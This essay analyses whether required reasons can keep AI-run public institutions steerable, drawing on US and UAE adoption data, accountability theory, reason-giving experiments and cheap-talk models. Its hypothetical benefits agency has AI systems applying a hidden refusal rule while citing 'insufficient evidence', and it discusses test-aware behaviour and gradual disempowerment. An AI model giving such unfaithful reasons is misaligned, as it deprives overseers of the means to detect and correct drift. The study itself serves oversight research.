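# Whether required reasons can keep AI-run institutions open to human steering

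## AI-run institutions, legibility and the idea of steering through reasons

An AI-run institution is a body, such as a benefits agency or a licensing office, in which AI systems make or carry out most decisions, whoever holds formal authority over it. A minister may still head the body and a legislature may still fund it, but they may lose the ability to steer it. To steer it, someone has to notice that the institution is departing from what people want of it, and someone has to change its course. A gradual departure of this kind is usually called drift.

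A duty to give reasons is one long-standing safeguard against losing control of an expert body. A required reason is a statement of grounds that an institution must issue with a decision, a rule or a change of system. Examples include a letter telling a claimant why an agency refused her benefit and the statement of "basis and purpose" that US federal agencies publish with a new rule. Courts and legislatures came to rely on such statements because they could not redo the experts' work. It is a newer question whether this safeguard still works when AI systems make the decisions and perhaps write the reasons too, and governments are adopting AI fast enough to make the question a practical one.

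### How far governments have gone

The United States publishes a yearly inventory of AI uses in its federal agencies. The 2025 edition, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) last updated in mid-April 2026, lists 3,611 uses and marks 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Government Executive reports a rise of 105% across 56 agencies, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69% across 41 agencies. Government Executive starts from a 2024 total of 1,757 uses, while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. Some of the rise comes from changes in reporting, which NASA's spokeswoman gave as the reason its count went from 18 to 425, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI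 use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

None of these totals measures how much AI decides. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI, so a trial in one office counts the same as a system used on every claim in the country. The inventory includes planned and retired uses and excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Among uses for which agencies reported a stage of development, Brookings found that nearly 60% were still in pilot or pre-deployment.

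The high-impact label is more relevant. It applies when an AI system's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on, for instance, a person's rights, health or access to public services. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), an August memo from the government's personnel office, applies this test to hiring. Under the memo, AI output is a principal basis when officials approve it without reviewing the underlying record themselves. By that standard, an agency can be AI-run even if a person signs every decision.

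However, agencies decide for themselves whether their uses meet the test. They placed 110 uses in a category for those that appear high-impact but that the agency has judged are not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" standard was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, pointed out that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision process than whether it is the main basis for the decision. Agencies' disclosures about safeguards are also incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some of the risk information that OMB requires, which includes whether a person can appeal against the outcome. Seventeen uses at the Social Security Administration, about half of its total, support service delivery and benefits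 processing.

The United Arab Emirates plans to go much further. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government "sectors, services, and operations" would move to agentic AI within two years. The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and says the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) defines agentic AI as systems that break a task into parts and pursue a complex objective over long periods, while a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. The post, which a working group of government officials wrote in its own name, warns that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

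The Emirati plan now has some limits. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said that about 30% of services carry more risk than the government will tolerate, and that an agent's decision affecting someone's livelihood is "a red line", according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services*. Every federal agent must also connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning. The services already running look mostly routine. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a survey the state news agency published in late October, lists automatic renewal of certain licences in Abu Dhabi, a first trade-licence renewal by agentic AI in Ajman, and electricity and water activation in Dubai, alongside services still in development. A month later, WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government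 launches partnerships* (2026) repeated the two-year target but referred to "models supported by Agentic AI", which is looser than the wording of the April announcement. These are the government's descriptions of its own programme, and they count services and requests. Abu Dhabi's main platform, for example, is reported to process 95% of requests "using AI", but that figure doesn't show what the AI decided.

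Ramos, a former UNESCO assistant director-general, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, called the plan reckless. They argued that in a government run by agentic AI, nobody can say clearly who is in charge or who made a decision. Al Olama replies to that kind of objection that the institution which deploys an agent is responsible for the harm the agent does. A person harmed by an agent would then know where to complain, but not which official chose the rule that hurt him or who could change it.

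Neither the American inventory nor the Emirati announcements show a whole agency run by AI. The larger worry is the cumulative effect of many such steps. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over states, economies and cultures without a sudden takeover or a coordinated grab for power by AI systems. Each handover makes sense on its own, because the machine is cheaper or better and those who refuse it lose out to those who accept it. Elections and offices remain, but institutions need people less and less, and what they produce may drift from what people want. The paper adds that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. The argument is conceptual and concerns whole societies. A reader can doubt its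 endpoint, which the paper thinks could plausibly be human extinction, and still take seriously a smaller version in which an agency's director signs everything but cannot say where the agency is going.

### Legibility and its reversal

The term "legibility", used here for how well people can see where an institution is going, comes from *Seeing Like a State* (1998), in which the political scientist James C. Scott used it to describe a society that its rulers can read. Early modern states knew little about their subjects. Land passed by local custom, measures varied from town to town and many people had no fixed surname. Officials imposed permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers, and could then tax and conscript people they had never met. Scott was largely interested in the harm this simplification did. In one of his main examples, German foresters came to see the forest as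 the timber it would yield and planted it in uniform rows. The first harvests were excellent, but later plantings declined because the foresters, in clearing away what they did not count, had removed much of what kept the forest alive.

The legal scholar Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses "scrutability" to mean how well society can read the state, and describes it as "something like the inverse" of Scott's legibility. Decisional scrutability is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a particular decision. Responsibility scrutability is whether they can identify the official or institution responsible for it. An institution can have either without the other. For example, a benefits formula may be fully public even though nobody can find out who chose it. A minister may also take full responsibility for a decision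 that nobody, including her, can follow.

Caputo treats this as part of an older dilemma. Governments need expert bodies to handle hard problems, but that expertise makes the bodies difficult for courts, legislatures and the public to oversee. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical case about air pollution: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." American law responded by clarifying which body was responsible for what, requiring reasoned decisions on a written record, and forcing disclosure. These measures made particular decisions easier to review but together made government harder to understand, an effect Caputo calls the scrutability tax. When the Environmental Protection Agency last revised its standard for fine-particle pollution, changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble, although the statute calls for a "concise general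 statement".

That example gives reason to doubt that legibility grows with the volume of reasons. Caputo himself is hopeful that AI could make government easier to understand by putting technical material into plain terms and identifying the assumptions behind a decision, provided that the law also requires proper records of the AI systems involved. Scott's account of foresters suggests a different caution, though he did not apply it to this case. Rulers changed the forest to make it legible. An agency required to be legible may likewise learn to make decisions that are easy to explain, which may not be the right ones.

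Institutional legibility, in the sense that matters for steering, is how well outsiders can understand what an institution is doing, why, and who is responsible. This is a little broader than Caputo's pair, because a person could understand every decision and know who signed it, yet still miss the direction in which ten thousand decisions are taking the institution.

### Accountability and delegation

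An institution can be legible without being accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct, the forum can ask questions, and the two can debate whether the explanation is good enough. The forum then passes judgement, and the actor may face formal consequences, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. Accountability requires information, debate and consequences. An agency that posts its data on a website and never answers questions about them is transparent but, on Bovens's account, not yet accountable.

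A duty to give reasons meets only part of this scheme. It gives the forum information and something to argue with, but the consequences have to come from an appeal court, a budget committee, an election or some other source of pressure. Accountability is also mostly about what an actor has already done, whereas steering is about what the institution does next. A tribunal can quash a bad refusal, and even compensate the claimant, without changing the rule that keeps producing such refusals.

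Principal-agent theory, which economists developed and political scientists adopted, addresses why an overseer should need reasons. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows more about the work than the principal does. A surgeon, for example, can tell more easily than the patient whether an operation was necessary. The agent may exploit this advantage, or may simply do the job in a way the principal would not have chosen. Caputo cites the classic application to government, by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987), who argued that agencies may become more expert than the politicians who delegate to them, and that administrative procedures narrow that gap and give politicians back some control. An overseer here is anyone placed to judge the institution, such as a citizen, legislator, court or auditor.

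AI adds a step to the chain of delegation. Voters delegate to a legislature, the legislature to an agency, and the agency's officials to an AI system, often through the company that built it. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed AI uses whose origin US agencies disclosed, according to Brookings. Even if the AI system has no interests of its own, the old problem of delegation appears when the target its builders gave it differs slightly from the legislature's purpose and nobody higher up can see the difference. Requiring reasons is meant to close this gap with information the agent supplies about itself. The agent is asked because it knows the most, but it is also the party under scrutiny.

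### From a purpose to a change of course

An imaginary agency pays disability benefits, and its AI systems decide 10,000 claims a month. It must pay eligible people promptly and limit wrongful payments. A human director holds formal authority over it. The agency would cross the Emirati red line because its decisions affect livelihoods, and it would almost certainly count as high-impact under the American definition.

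Nobody in charge of the agency can read every letter it issues. At ten minutes a letter, reading one month's decisions would take about 1,670 hours, or ten people working full time. The agency's two duties also conflict. If the AI systems ask every claimant for another medical report, they will catch some wrongful payments and delay many rightful ones. The law that set up the agency does not specify how many weeks of delay are acceptable to prevent one error. The systems therefore decide this trade-off themselves, claim by claim, whether or not anyone intended them to.

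For required reasons to keep this agency open to steering, five things have to happen in order:

1. The legislature delegates a purpose, in terms definite enough for someone to judge later whether the agency is serving it.
2. The AI systems decide claims, and in doing so settle the questions that the purpose left open.
3. The agency states its reasons, and the reasons are faithful, meaning that they name the factors that in fact produced the decisions.
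4. An overseer compares the reasons with the purpose, across many decisions and against a baseline, which is a fixed earlier record of decisions or aims.
5. Someone with authority changes the agency's course, and the AI systems then decide differently.

The chain can break at any point, and a late break makes the earlier steps useless. Suppose the systems begin to refuse claims whenever the doctor's report is more than six months old, which raises refusals by one percentage point and leaves a hundred more people a month without the benefit. If every letter gives the true reason, each one looks reasonable, and nobody sees the pattern until someone compares the letters. If the letters cite "insufficient evidence" instead, an auditor could read thousands of them and never learn about the six-month rule. And if the auditor does find the rule and reports it, but the director has no power to make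 the contractor change the system, the refusals continue.

A duty to give reasons could help even if no overseer reads them, because having to write the reason down might change the decision.

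## What a duty to give reasons does to the decision-maker

Suppose a human official at the imaginary benefits agency is inclined to refuse a claim. Because she has to give the claimant written reasons, she might reread the file and notice that the doctor's report supports the claim. She might also worry that a tribunal will read her letter and overturn the refusal, or that her colleagues will think less of her if the letter is weak.

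The legal scholar Edward Stiglitz (2021), in *Empty Reasons?*, finds the same three channels in the literature: deliberation, review and reputation. Having to explain a choice may make people reflect on it and consider interests other than their own. Written reasons give a court or a superior something to examine, and perhaps grounds for a sanction. Officials also care what their peers think of their reasoning. Stiglitz expects these pressures to matter most where ordinary incentives are weak. A federal judge, for example, is almost impossible to fire, earns the same salary however well she does the job, and never faces the voters.

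The legal realists, a school of thought that arose about a century ago, doubted that reasons do any of this. In their view, a judge reaches the result first and finds the reasons afterwards. Stronger versions hold that reasons are so flexible, and self-deception so easy, that an official can justify nearly anything she already wanted to do. Stiglitz concedes that some evidence supports the realists, including studies in which political affiliation dominates how Supreme Court justices vote. If the realists are right, a duty to give reasons should change decisions very little.

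### A natural experiment in federal procurement

Researchers can seldom test this on real officials, because officials give reasons for nearly every important decision, which leaves no comparison group. Stiglitz found an exception in US federal contracting. Since a 1984 statute, agencies have had to publish a justification for most contracts that they award without inviting rival firms to bid. This duty did not at first cover the 8(a) programme, which reserves contracts for small firms owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people and groups. The programme was worth between $11 billion and $17 billion a year in the period he studied. Congress, apparently worried about the programme's growth and possible corruption, later extended the duty to 8(a) contracts worth more than $20 million, and the new rules took effect on 16 March 2011.

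From that day, an official who wanted to award a large 8(a) contract without competition had to describe the agency's needs, cite the legal exemption, and state that the award was in the agency's best interest and that its cost was fair. Another official had to approve the justification, and the agency had to publish it. Officials did not have to justify smaller contracts or contracts they opened to competition. Congress did not change the legal test for when agencies had to hold a competition, so any change in behaviour should come from the duty to justify.

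Stiglitz used a difference-in-differences method, comparing large contracts with small ones before and after the reform. His data covered about 2,500 new contracts from January 2007 to September 2015, all worth more than $4 million (or $6.5 million in manufacturing), the level at which the law generally called for competition. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the reform. He found no significant divergence between them in the year before it, which supports that assumption. In the simplest version, the chance of a competition for a large contract rose by 25 percentage points relative to small ones. The estimate is 35 points when he allows for differences between years and agencies, and 31 when he also adds characteristics of the firms and the place of work.

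The working paper reports a larger fall in the chance of a non-competitive award, of 35 to 50 percentage points. The upper figure comes from comparing contracts just above $20 million with those just below it, which works only if nobody adjusts a contract's value to put it on one side of the threshold. The working paper found little sign of this after the reform, but in the published version of *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2025) reports that "sophisticated entities" did sort themselves around the threshold. If the contracts hardest to justify ended up just below it, the comparison would exaggerate the effect, so the 50-point figure deserves little weight.

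The published version keeps the difference-in-differences result, which changed little in the working paper when Stiglitz dropped every contract within $1 million of the threshold. The sorting is itself some evidence against the realists, because people would not go out of their way to avoid a requirement they thought was a meaningless formality.

Agencies also made fewer large awards. The working paper's estimate implies that the number fell by a little over half relative to small awards, though it rests on only 36 observations. The drop complicates the main result, because the competitive share of awards can rise without any official switching to competition. If an agency makes 100 large awards, 60 of them competitive, and then abandons 35 of the 40 noncompetitive ones, the competitive share rises from 60% to 92%. Stiglitz cannot tell whether the lost contracts were favours that nobody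 could defend in public or good projects that officials dropped because of the procedure.

The mix of firms winning large contracts also changed. Relative to small contracts, the share of large awards going to firms owned by Native American tribes and similar groups fell by about 35 percentage points, while the share going to firms with addresses in the Washington area rose by about 21 points. Stiglitz suggests that Washington firms have easier access to lawyers who know how to handle such requirements, but he allows that tribal firms may have held more of the contracts that officials could not justify. Either way, the programme existed to help disadvantaged businesses, but officials had to give reasons only about competition. Requiring reasons seems to pull decisions towards whichever purpose the reasons must address. If the benefits agency had to justify every payment that might be wrongful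 but not its delays, its officials would probably learn to delay payments.

### Whether the burden did the work

A sceptic could accept all of these figures and still deny that the reasons mattered. Officials may have held a competition, shrunk the contract or given up the project just to avoid writing the justification, in which case any equally tiresome form would have had the same effect. One reason to suspect this is that the rule required the paperwork for only one option, an arrangement that lawyers call "comply or explain". This explanation also fits the fall in the number of awards and the gains of firms that could more easily get professional help.

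The paperwork seems minor for a $20 million contract, though. The justification that Stiglitz reproduces, for leased space at New York's JFK airport, runs to about five pages. Holding a competition also took work, since officials usually had to negotiate with several firms. An official who only wanted to save effort might well have written the justification instead. But this is a guess, because Stiglitz did not measure how much effort each option took. The reform also introduced requirements for writing, approval and publication all at once, so the procurement data cannot show which of them changed officials' behavior.

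Laboratory experiments can separate these readings better. In earlier work that Stiglitz describes in *Empty Reasons?*, participants played something like a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share and the other has no say. Those who had to explain themselves gave more, and the effect seemed particularly strong if they expected someone to review the explanation. A mean split is harder to defend than a generous one. But the burden reading does not easily explain the result, because a player who has to explain any split saves no effort by being generous.

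Stiglitz, in *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, reports further experiments on people who had a duty to act for someone else. Requiring reasons strongly deterred them from abusing their position, but mainly when someone would review whether the reasons were reasonable, as a court might. Writing takes effort whether or not anyone reviews the result, so effort alone cannot explain this pattern. A defender of the burden reading could rightly reply that people work harder on a text that someone will check, but would then be conceding that the prospect of a reader matters.

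His book *The Reasoning State* (2022) reports a similar pattern. Law professor Kevin Stack writes in a commentary on the book, *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, that participants who had to give reasons followed the law more closely, particularly when they knew that someone would review what they wrote. Observers also thought better of decisions that came with reasons, especially when the decision itself looked dubious. The book's chapter on observers, *Reasoning Dividends* (Stiglitz 2022), finds that giving reasons adds to their trust separately from the substance of the decision. A duty to give reasons may therefore make bad decisions rarer and the remaining bad ones easier to accept.

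Writing down reasons seems to have less effect when nobody will review them. The political scientist Blumenau asked some respondents in a British survey to write down reasons before giving their opinions on six political issues. This had very little effect on how consistent, stable or polarised their opinions were. It is only indirect evidence about agencies, because the respondents were giving political opinions, not making official decisions that affect people's benefits. But it fits Stiglitz's finding that giving reasons has the most effect when someone will examine them.

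### When accountability improves judgement

Being answerable to someone doesn't reliably improve thinking either. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychological research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not benefit judgement. For accountability to help, people need to expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and they must not feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

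An earlier experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, helps to explain why. It tested a model in which people respond to accountability in one of three ways. If they know what the audience thinks and have not committed themselves, they save effort by saying what it wants to hear. If they don't know what it thinks, they consider the question from more sides. If they have already taken a position, they put their effort into defending it.

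An official at the benefits agency who knows that the director wants fewer payments can therefore satisfy the duty by writing refusals that please the director. If she has already refused the claim when she starts the letter, she will probably look for reasons to support the refusal, as the realists describe. Their description fits less well if she knows before opening the file that an independent tribunal may read her reasons. When the duty starts to affect the official and who she expects to read her reasons seem to matter more than the length of the letter.

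### The same duty on an AI system

Writing reasons is almost no burden for an AI system. A language model can produce five pages of justification as easily for a $5,000 payment as for a $20 million contract. Any part of the procurement effect, or of the fall in awards, that came from officials avoiding paperwork would then be lost. This is an inference, since Stiglitz studied human officials. It also suggests that an agency that wants to restore the burden has to make decisions depend on something else in limited supply, such as human attention. If 3,000 of the agency's 10,000 monthly claims ended in refusal and an official had to spend ten minutes approving each refusal, the approvals would take 500 hours a month. That might restrain a system that refuses too readily, or it might only lead officials to approve refusals without reading them.

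Deliberation has a closer equivalent in machines. Most language models write one word at a time, and each word depends on what came before. Written reasoning can therefore affect a model's answer only if the model writes it first. The agency can control this order, which it never could with human officials.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) is the most direct test of whether asking for an explanation changes a model's choices. The study had 20 models choose between gambles and give the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a short mathematical one. Models built for conversation usually moved closer to the option with the higher expected payoff when asked for one sentence. The gain was often smaller when they were asked for mathematics. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception and moved away from the higher payoff with both kinds of explanation. More than half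 of the models trained for mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed their choices.

This is plausibly because models of the second kind already reason before answering, so a request for reasons adds little. But the experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles and did not separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it. No one was going to review the explanations, either. The experiment is evidence only about deliberation, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

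Other experiments point to the same divide between weaker and stronger models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested models that grade other models' answers, with and without a detailed explanation before the verdict. Without the explanation, most became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, the weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the best held steady or improved slightly.

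Reasoning first can change what a model decides, as well as how consistently it decides. In moral dilemmas that set a group against an individual, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that models chose to save the group more often when they reasoned before deciding than when they decided first. Reasons written before the decision also appealed more to duties and rules, and less to consequences, than reasons written after it. An agency that moved the explanation from the end of the process to the beginning might therefore get different decisions, though not necessarily better ones.

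A model told to give its reasons before its verdict may still settle on the verdict first. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studied LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. When it checked factual claims, it settled on a verdict within the first few rounds, well before it had completed the justification, even when its instructions put the justification first. The realists said something similar about judges. The paper attributes the early verdicts partly to the simplicity of true-or-false questions, and reasoning may affect the verdict more in harder cases. On the same task, putting the justification first raised the accuracy of one ordinary left-to-right model from 69.7% to 72.5% and lowered another's from 89.5% to 88.0%.

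All of these comparisons change the model's instructions, and the new wording can affect its decisions apart from any effect of giving reasons. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), which had models play dictator games, warns that slight changes of wording can significantly alter their decisions. A model that gives more after being told to justify itself may be reacting to the word "justify". An experiment meant to show that giving reasons changes decisions should test several wordings and include an instruction of the same length that asks for something irrelevant.

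Review is harder to carry over because a model has no salary or career to protect, but it may still respond to a reviewer. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, gave models the role of a senior associate on an audit team and asked them to estimate a balance in a client's accounts. Someone then told the model, without new evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low. Across twelve model settings, the models shifted their estimates under pressure from the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank and a reviewer from another firm, but mostly not from the client's finance chief. When the partner or the finance chief added a hint of a career benefit, the models shifted their estimates less, and their responses described the hint as a threat to their independence.

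Human auditors also tend to yield to superiors, but the classic explanation is that they want approval. Wang's models had nothing to gain, so he interprets any effect as the model treating the objection as information. This is awkward for oversight because a mistaken reviewer can change the model's judgement, and a threat or promise may not work as intended. Wang recommends that such a system revise a judgement only when given new evidence. But he applied pressure after the model had formed its estimate, so his experiment does not show how a model behaves when it only expects a review.

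Research on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test comes closer to that question. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) strengthened or suppressed this awareness in several models and found that their behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model and the task. If an agency told its AI system that a tribunal would read every letter, the system's decisions might therefore change, but the agency could not assume in advance that they would be more careful.

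Concern for reputation is perhaps the least likely to improve an AI system's decisions. *SODE* (2026) proposes testing for this concern by comparing a model's choices when it expects future partners to see them with its choices when it believes they are anonymous. *CoopEval* (2026) tested whether models cooperate more when others can see their record. Reputation sustained cooperation much less effectively than repeated play with the same partner. Models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. These games between models are very different from the work of a benefits office, but they give no reason to expect that an AI system would write a better decision to protect its reputation.

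The people around the system, such as a director, a contractor or an official who approves a new version, can still lose a job, a contract or the respect of colleagues. At the imaginary agency, a duty to justify each refusal would put little pressure on them, because the system writes the letters. A duty to justify the six-month rule before anyone installed it would put pressure on them while they could still change their minds, which is when Tetlock expects accountability to help. But it would worry them only if a reader could tell a good justification from a merely fluent one.

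## What a stated reason tells an overseer

An auditor at the imaginary benefits agency reads one of the agency's letters, which refuses a claim for "insufficient evidence". The agency knows far more about the claim than she does. The letter is useful to her only if the agency would have written something different had it decided on other grounds. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, and their models show fairly precisely when a statement from a better-informed party is useful.

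### When more information always helps

The most encouraging finding comes from Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*. A principal hires an agent but cannot see his effort, only the result, which depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Paying him by results encourages effort but also exposes him to risk, which he dislikes. Holmstrom asked when a further signal would allow them to write a better contract. He found that a signal has value if and only if it is informative, meaning that it reveals something about the agent's effort that the result does not.

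Let x be the result, y the signal and a the effort. The signal is uninformative if the joint probability of x and y can be written as f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a). Only h depends on effort, and h does not include y, so someone who already knows x learns nothing more about a from y. In every other case, both parties can gain from using the signal.

In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If both sides can find out whether he maintains the part that failed, the contract can pay him more for the same running time when he does not. Even a very noisy signal, such as one from casual supervision, makes a better contract possible.

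Holmstrom assumes that the signal costs nothing, that both parties can observe it and write it into the contract, and that the agent dislikes risk. His proof also relies on a mathematical shortcut, though *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a condition that does not need it. For required reasons, who produces the signal matters more than any of this. The repairman's effort affects which part is likely to fail, but he does not write the report on the failure, whereas the benefits agency writes its own letters.

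An auditor learns nothing from the phrase "insufficient evidence" if it appears in 60% of refusals both when the AI systems read the files carefully and when they apply a hidden rule. If it appears in 90% of refusals under careful reading and 60% under the hidden rule, and she started with even odds, seeing the phrase in a refusal should raise her estimate that the systems read carefully from 50% to 60%. Holmstrom's result implies that refusal letters are worth having when their wording is informative in this way, but it doesn't guarantee that an agency will write such letters.

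### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an agent who chooses his own message. In the standard example, adapted here to the benefits agency, the director decides what share of claimants must supply a new medical report. The right share, t, can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the AI systems know t. They send the director a message, and she then sets the share, a.

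Her loss is (a − t)², so it grows quickly as she moves away from the right share. The systems' loss is (a − t − b)², so it is smallest when the share is b higher than the right one. Sending the message adds nothing to the systems' loss and she cannot check it, so economists call it cheap talk.

Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in a paper also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, explain why honest reporting breaks down. If the director believed every figure, the systems would report t + b and get exactly the share they favour. She can foresee this, so she will not simply believe exact figures.

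Vaguer messages can survive. The systems can report which range t falls in, and the director then picks the middle of that range. At the boundary between two ranges, both answers must suit the systems equally well, or they would misreport the cases near it. From this condition Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, derives a rule for the cut points:

tₙ₊₁ = 2tₙ − tₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. With b = 1/20, the difference is 1/5. Three ranges fit between 0 and 1, with widths of 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15 and cut points at 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth would not fit, because the upper three would take up at least 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5, which is more than 1. In effect, the systems can tell the director "few", "some" or "many", and she then requires new reports from 7%, 30% or 73% of claimants. Once b reaches 1/4, even two ranges do not fit, and no message is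 informative.

| Gap between the targets (b) | Most messages that can survive | Cut points | Director's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 6 percentage points |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 13 percentage points |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 18 percentage points |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 29 percentage points |

The typical error here is the square root of the director's average loss when the two sides communicate as informatively as they can. They may do worse. Wolitzky points out that, however close the two targets are, it is always possible for the messages to mean nothing and the director to ignore them.

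In this model, drift is an increase in b. Unverified reasons therefore carry the least information when drift is greatest, which is when an overseer most needs them.

The model also makes the optimistic assumption that the director knows b, so vague messages leave her ignorant but do not mislead her. If b drifts gradually, she may not know it. Suppose b rises from 0.05 to 0.25 and she keeps responding to the three messages as before. The systems would then serve their target best by never reporting "few" and by reporting "many" whenever the right share was above 27%. She would demand new reports from 62% of claimants on average, when the right average is 50%. The disappearance of "few" would be a clue to the drift if someone was counting how often each message was sent.

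Because the ranges widen, a message that goes against the agent's known leaning is more precise than one that agrees with it. With b = 0.05, "few" narrows the right share to a range of 13 percentage points, and "many" narrows it to 53. If everyone knows that the systems lean towards strictness, an auditor learns more from a letter explaining why they paid a doubtful claim than from one explaining a refusal.

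Wolitzky shows that systems can remain fully honest despite a small gap between the targets when there are only a few possible truths. If the right share could only be 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, systems with b = 0.05 would gain nothing by exaggerating, because the next answer up would be 20 points above their target, while the truth would be only 5 points below it. This suggests asking an agency whether its system used the age of the doctor's report, a yes-or-no question, before asking how weak the evidence was.

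A party that always wants the same thing can still make credible comparisons. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller with two goods wants the buyer to buy either one. The buyer would learn nothing from praise for both, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and reporting it raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A system that favours more checks everywhere might likewise rank two groups of claims honestly by how much they need checking. Wolitzky warns that such results may be fragile, because a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller reports.

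### What makes a reason worth believing

Legislators who lack officials' expertise can still keep control of the decisions they delegate, depending on what they can learn. Some political scientists used to assume that expert officials would systematically mislead legislators, so delegating a decision meant giving it up. Others assumed that legislators' oversight was enough to prevent this. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models both delegation and oversight, and derives conditions under which each side is right.

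The most direct way for an overseer to learn from a stated reason is to check it. If the agency can withhold a document but cannot forge it, an auditor who knows the document exists can treat its absence as a bad sign. But she needs access to the case file and some way of knowing what it should contain.

A second opinion can also work as a check. Wolitzky describes a case in which a receiver hears from two informed senders, believes them if they agree, and does something they both dislike if they disagree. Each sender then has reason to be honest as long as the other is. The benefits agency could put the same claims to two AI systems from different companies. But if both systems had learned the same mistake from similar training data, they would agree and still be wrong.

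Penalties let an auditor deter false reasons with fewer checks. A false reason does not pay when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a contractor saves $10 with each false reason, and the auditor examines 1% of letters and recognises half of the false reasons in them. The chance of detection is 0.5%, so the penalty has to be more than $2,000. If she also wrongly condemns 10% of the true reasons she examines, a true reason has a 0.1% chance of being penalised. Honesty then reduces the contractor's risk by only 0.4 percentage points, and the penalty has to exceed $2,500.

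Holmstrom notes that if a check reveals exactly what the agent did and the penalty can be high enough, an arbitrarily small chance of checking is sufficient. But real penalties are limited, because a contractor can go bankrupt and a court may refuse to impose a ruinous fine for one bad letter.

AI systems make detection easier in one way, because they repeat themselves, while a human official might write a single false letter that nobody ever finds. The hidden six-month rule would affect about 100 of the agency's 3,000 refusals every month. An auditor who read 30 randomly chosen refusals a month and recognised half of the false reasons among them would have about a 40% chance of catching the rule each month, and would almost certainly catch it within a year. These odds depend heavily on how often she recognises a false reason.

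A milder penalty is the burden of lying itself, such as the trouble of keeping a false story consistent. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik adds such a burden to Sobel and Crawford's model and finds that more information can get through. Human officials may feel this burden partly as discomfort, but it isn't safe to assume that an AI system does.

An overseer who cannot follow an agency's argument can still learn from how much the agency spends on making it. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson applied this idea in *A Costly Signaling Theory of "Hard Look" Judicial Review* (2006) to the review in which American courts ask whether an agency gave adequate reasons and considered the evidence. A judge may be unable to tell whether a rule on air pollution is sound, but she can see whether the agency justified it thoroughly. If a thorough justification costs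 $1 million in staff time, the agency will write one for a rule that it values at $3 million and abandon a rule that it values at $500,000. The judge can therefore infer from a thorough justification that the rule is worth more to the agency than the $1 million it spent.

The judge learns how much the agency wants the rule, which is a good guide to the public benefit only if the agency and the public want roughly the same things. An agency that has drifted badly may want its rule very much. The signal also depends on a thorough justification being expensive to produce. Once an AI system can produce one for a few dollars, the agency will write one for both rules, and the judge can no longer tell them apart. The lower cost that would remove the burden in Stiglitz's procurement study would also remove this signal.

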